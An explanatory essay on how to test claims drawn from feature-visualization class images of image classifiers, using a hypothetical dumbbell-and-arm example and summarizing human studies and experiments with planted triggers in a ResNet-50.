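Suppose a class image for "dumbbell" shows an arm, as Google's did in 2015, and someone concludes that the network uses the arm to recognize dumbbells. That conclusion could mean that an arm raises the dumbbell score, that the network misses dumbbells without an arm, or that an arm alone is enough for the network to report a dumbbell. The class image supports only the first meaning, and only for images like itself. To test the claim on photographs, we need to decide which results would count against it and then look for them. All networks and numbers in the example below are hypothetical.

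### Repeating the ascent

A single class image may depend on its starting point, so the easiest check is to make, say, 20 images from different random starts and have someone who doesn't know the claim describe them. If 18 of them contain an arm, the starting image is not responsible for it. If only two do, the arm appears at only a few local optima and may have little effect on the score. The ascent can reach almost as high a score without an arm if, for example, images with one average 40 and images without one average 39.

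The next step is to repeat the ascent with other priors, which helps to tell whether the arm comes from the classifier or from the prior. If the arm disappears under a weaker prior, the result is ambiguous, because the image may have become too noisy to read. A robust classifier would give a clearer image, but that image would be evidence about a different network.

### Looking at photographs

The highest-scoring photographs can count against the claim. If several of the top nine show dumbbells on a rack with nobody near them, the network can give a high score without an arm. If all nine show arms, the claim could still be true, but the photographs don't show how much of the score comes from the arm rather than the dumbbell it is holding. Counting arms in the training photographs doesn't settle this either. If 90% of the dumbbell photographs contain an arm, the network could have learned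 the association, but it may not have.

### Adding and removing the arm

To test whether the arm itself raises the dumbbell score, we cover the arm and leave the dumbbell visible. We do this in 200 photographs of held dumbbells that played no part in forming the claim, and record the change in the class score. The patch itself may lower the score, because the network has rarely seen a grey rectangle in a photograph, so we also cover an equal area of background in a separate copy of each photograph. If covering the arm lowers the score by 5 on average and covering the background lowers it by 2, the arm accounts for about 3.

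For the addition test, we paste an arm into photographs with and without a dumbbell. We also paste in a leg of the same size for comparison. If the leg raises the score as much as the arm does, the network is responding to skin or limbs in general.

The table gives the average dumbbell score of four networks, each of which needs a score of 6 to label a photograph "dumbbell".

| Network | Neither | Arm only | Dumbbell only | Both |
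|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Network A needs only the dumbbell and network B only the arm, as in the two cases from the previous section. Network C needs both. In network D, the arm doesn't affect the score in photographs, so the class image was misleading about photographs, even if an arm raises the score in the optimized image.

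Removing the arm from photographs that show both the object and an arm lowers the score by 8 in network B and 7 in network C, so this test alone hardly distinguishes the two networks. Adding an arm to photographs that show neither does distinguish them, because it raises the score by 8 in B but only 1 in C.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a similar test to confirm that a network relies on a misleading signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the associated class, add the signal, and measure the fraction that the network now assigns to that class, which they call the spurious score. They counted a network as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every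 signal and class.

On photographs without a dumbbell, this score would be 1 for network B and 0 for the other three. It would not show the arm's effect in A, where the label doesn't change, or in C, where the arm matters only next to a dumbbell. Recording the change in the class score as well avoids this. The scores of other classes are also worth recording, because an arm might raise the score for "barbell" even more than the score for "dumbbell".

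A saliency map that highlights the arm cannot replace these tests, because Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps tended to highlight a planted tag even when the network did not rely on it.

### Can people predict a unit's response from optimized images?

Someone who trusts a class image without running these tests assumes that it lets them predict how the network will respond to photographs. Two groups of experiments measured how well people can make such predictions for units inside a network.

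Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two photographs and asked which one activated a certain channel more strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, to make the task as easy as possible. As a guide, participants also saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very little. These guide images were either photographs or images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues.

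In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% (±4) of the time with optimized images and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without a guide, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, these figures fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels whose optimized images looked especially clear made no significant difference.

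Optimized images therefore carry information about a unit, but the simpler method of showing photographs gave people more. Photographs could have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That seems right for the dumbbell claim, which is about photographs.

However, the task doesn't require participants to know which part of an image activates the unit. Someone who has seen nine photographs of held dumbbells can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the arm or the weight matters. Optimized images should be better at showing which part matters, because the ascent adds what raises the response, while a photograph includes whatever was in the scene.

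In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a version of the removal test. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different area. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

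The study recruited 323 crowdworkers in total, and each of the five conditions included 50 of them:

| Guide shown to participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with optimized images, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

All the guides beat having no guide, but none was significantly better than another. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%, without any information about the unit. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. The squares were a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have made the task harder.

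### From hidden units to class scores

Both studies tested hidden channels, so their percentages don't apply directly to class images. A hidden channel has no name, so the viewer has to work out everything from the guide. For the class "dumbbell", most people would predict correctly that covering the dumbbell lowers the score, even without seeing the class image. Accuracy without a guide would therefore probably be higher than 60%, and the class image could help only with what the name doesn't reveal, such as the arm.

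A class score combines many features, so a class image may mix features that the images of hidden channels would show separately. The studies also tested only one way of making the images. Zimmermann and colleagues' result is still a good reason to do the removal test rather than predict its outcome from the image. A similar experiment with class images would need photographs for which the class name alone suggests the wrong answer.

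### Does the network process class images like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that if a class image for "cat" shows what the network uses in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as the photographs do. To test this, they made images for the class units in the last layer of Inception V1 and compared how the earlier layers responded to these images and to photographs.

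For each layer, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high when two images put the layer's units in a similar order from weakest to strongest response. They then rescaled the result so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0:

similarity = (r_image − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the correlation is 0.5 for two cats, 0.3 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.32 for a cat and the class image for "cat", the similarity is 0.1.

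Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was roughly zero, meaning that the network's response to a class image was about as similar to its response to a photograph of any other class as to one of the same class. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that the earliest layers may respond differently, since an optimized image can have different colours and textures, but they expected more similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

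This is strong evidence against treating a class image as a typical member of its class, but weaker evidence against a claim about one feature. A class image with no room, floor or ordinary lighting lacks much of what activates the middle layers in a photograph, and it may contain ten arms instead of one. Its overall similarity could therefore be low even if arms do raise the dumbbell score in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that high similarity would not guarantee that an image is trustworthy.

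Someone who can modify a network can make its optimized images unrepresentative of how it behaves on photographs, so an outside auditor can't rely on these images alone.

### What the highest-scoring image can't determine

Geirhos and colleagues also ask how well a perfect optimization would let us predict a unit's response to other images. Suppose we know which images produce the unit's highest and lowest possible responses, and what those responses are. If we guess the midpoint of the two responses for every other image, we are wrong by at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly telling whether a new image's response is closer to the highest or the lowest. Both results also hold when we know the network is piecewise linear.

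Two simple scores show why. Let d be the amount of dumbbell in an image and a the amount of arm, each between 0 and 1:

S₁ = 0.9d + 0.1a

S₂ = 0.1d + 0.9a

Both scores reach their maximum of 1 when d and a are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. The two optimized images are therefore the same for both classifiers. But a dumbbell without an arm scores 0.9 with the first classifier and 0.1 with the second.

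With an L2 penalty, the images would differ, because the amounts would be proportional to the weights. Someone who knew that the score was linear could then read off the weights. Knowing that the score is linear is the kind of additional knowledge that Geirhos and colleagues say a guarantee requires. A deep network has no such simple rule, and in the earlier ReLU example, changing the penalty strength reversed which pixel appeared more important.

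The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that readings of class images are usually wrong. It also applies only to someone who has only the two extreme images and their responses. The addition and removal tests can tell S₁ from S₂ because each photograph in them provides the score of another image.

### Finding planted faults

We rarely know in advance which interpretations of an ordinary network's class images are correct. To test interpretations against a known answer, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in a ResNet-50 by training it to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain trigger. They then tested whether people could identify the trigger from synthesized images.

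Researchers planted 12 triggers of three types in a network. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify images as "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to a whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network label images "cicada". The patches worked on at least 92% of test images, while the objects worked on 31% to 43%.

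For each trigger, participants saw ten images made by one of nine methods and chose among eight possible triggers. A different group of 100 people tested each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, making 1,000 in total. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants averaged less than 50% correct with any single method, and none of the methods worked for the style triggers.

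Two of the methods made class images for the wrong answer, such as "cicada". The one that used ascent in frequency space was among the worst methods, while the one that used a small network to generate the image was among the best. Both used the same classifier and target unit, so a reader's conclusion about the network could have depended heavily on which prior they tried. Class images also worked better than images for hidden units closely linked to the class. The group that saw all nine methods' images did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

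This test is easier than examining an unknown classifier because participants had a list that included the right answer, and because planted triggers tend to be unusually strong. Casper and colleagues also caution that a method that fails this test can still be useful for something else.

The network had four more triggers, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, which used an image generator, identified all four and beat the previous record of 49% for helping people recognize the 12 known triggers. Another entry found all four without synthesizing images. It measured which concepts, described in words, affected this network more than an ordinary one.

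Tagade and Rumbelow entered a method based on class images, with weak priors and a term that encouraged variety. They correctly guessed a spoon, a carrot and a chair but mistook a potted plant for a Christmas tree. They had earlier found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the stronger features of the class, so they replaced the score with a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. Even then, the triggers were hard to see. A class image that shows no trigger is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier has none.

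Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualizations could be used to detect unusual networks without human viewers. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and gathered 24 unusual ones. For each network, they measured how much its pictures differed from the normal networks' pictures, relative to how much the normal networks' pictures differed from each other. One of the five visualization methods optimized an image to reproduce a hidden layer's response to a photograph. It detected all six networks with a planted trigger, but only one of the four trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, and none of the three trained without one of the classes.

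These were not class images, and detecting a difference does not identify its cause. But the comparison would also be useful for the dumbbell claim, because if networks with different starting weights all produce dumbbell images with arms, the arms are not an accident of one training run.

### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know which fault to look for, though their study did not include synthesized images. Two hundred participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw a saliency map, a ranking of influential training images, or a measure of how much the classifier relied on named concepts.

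None of these explanations led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers unless the researchers mentioned possible misleading signals, and then only the measure of named concepts did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations for this purpose and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them.

A class image might suggest a concept that nobody would otherwise think to test, as the picture of the arm does for "arm". Defenders of optimized images can therefore reply that the images were meant to suggest hypotheses, not prove them. In 2017, Olah and colleagues warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and later work by Olah recommended looking at photographs as well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about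 it.

The reply is reasonable for this cautious use, but researchers have also made stronger claims for the images. The same 2017 article describes them as a way to understand what a model is "really looking for", and Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that the images did this better than photographs.

Even as a source of hypotheses, class images are harder to obtain than the highest-scoring photographs and were less helpful in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. They are most useful when no available photograph contains the feature the classifier responds to. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, so the top photographs for "cicada" might include one. The top photographs for "bullfrog" would probably not include the planted smiley face, but an optimized image could still show it.
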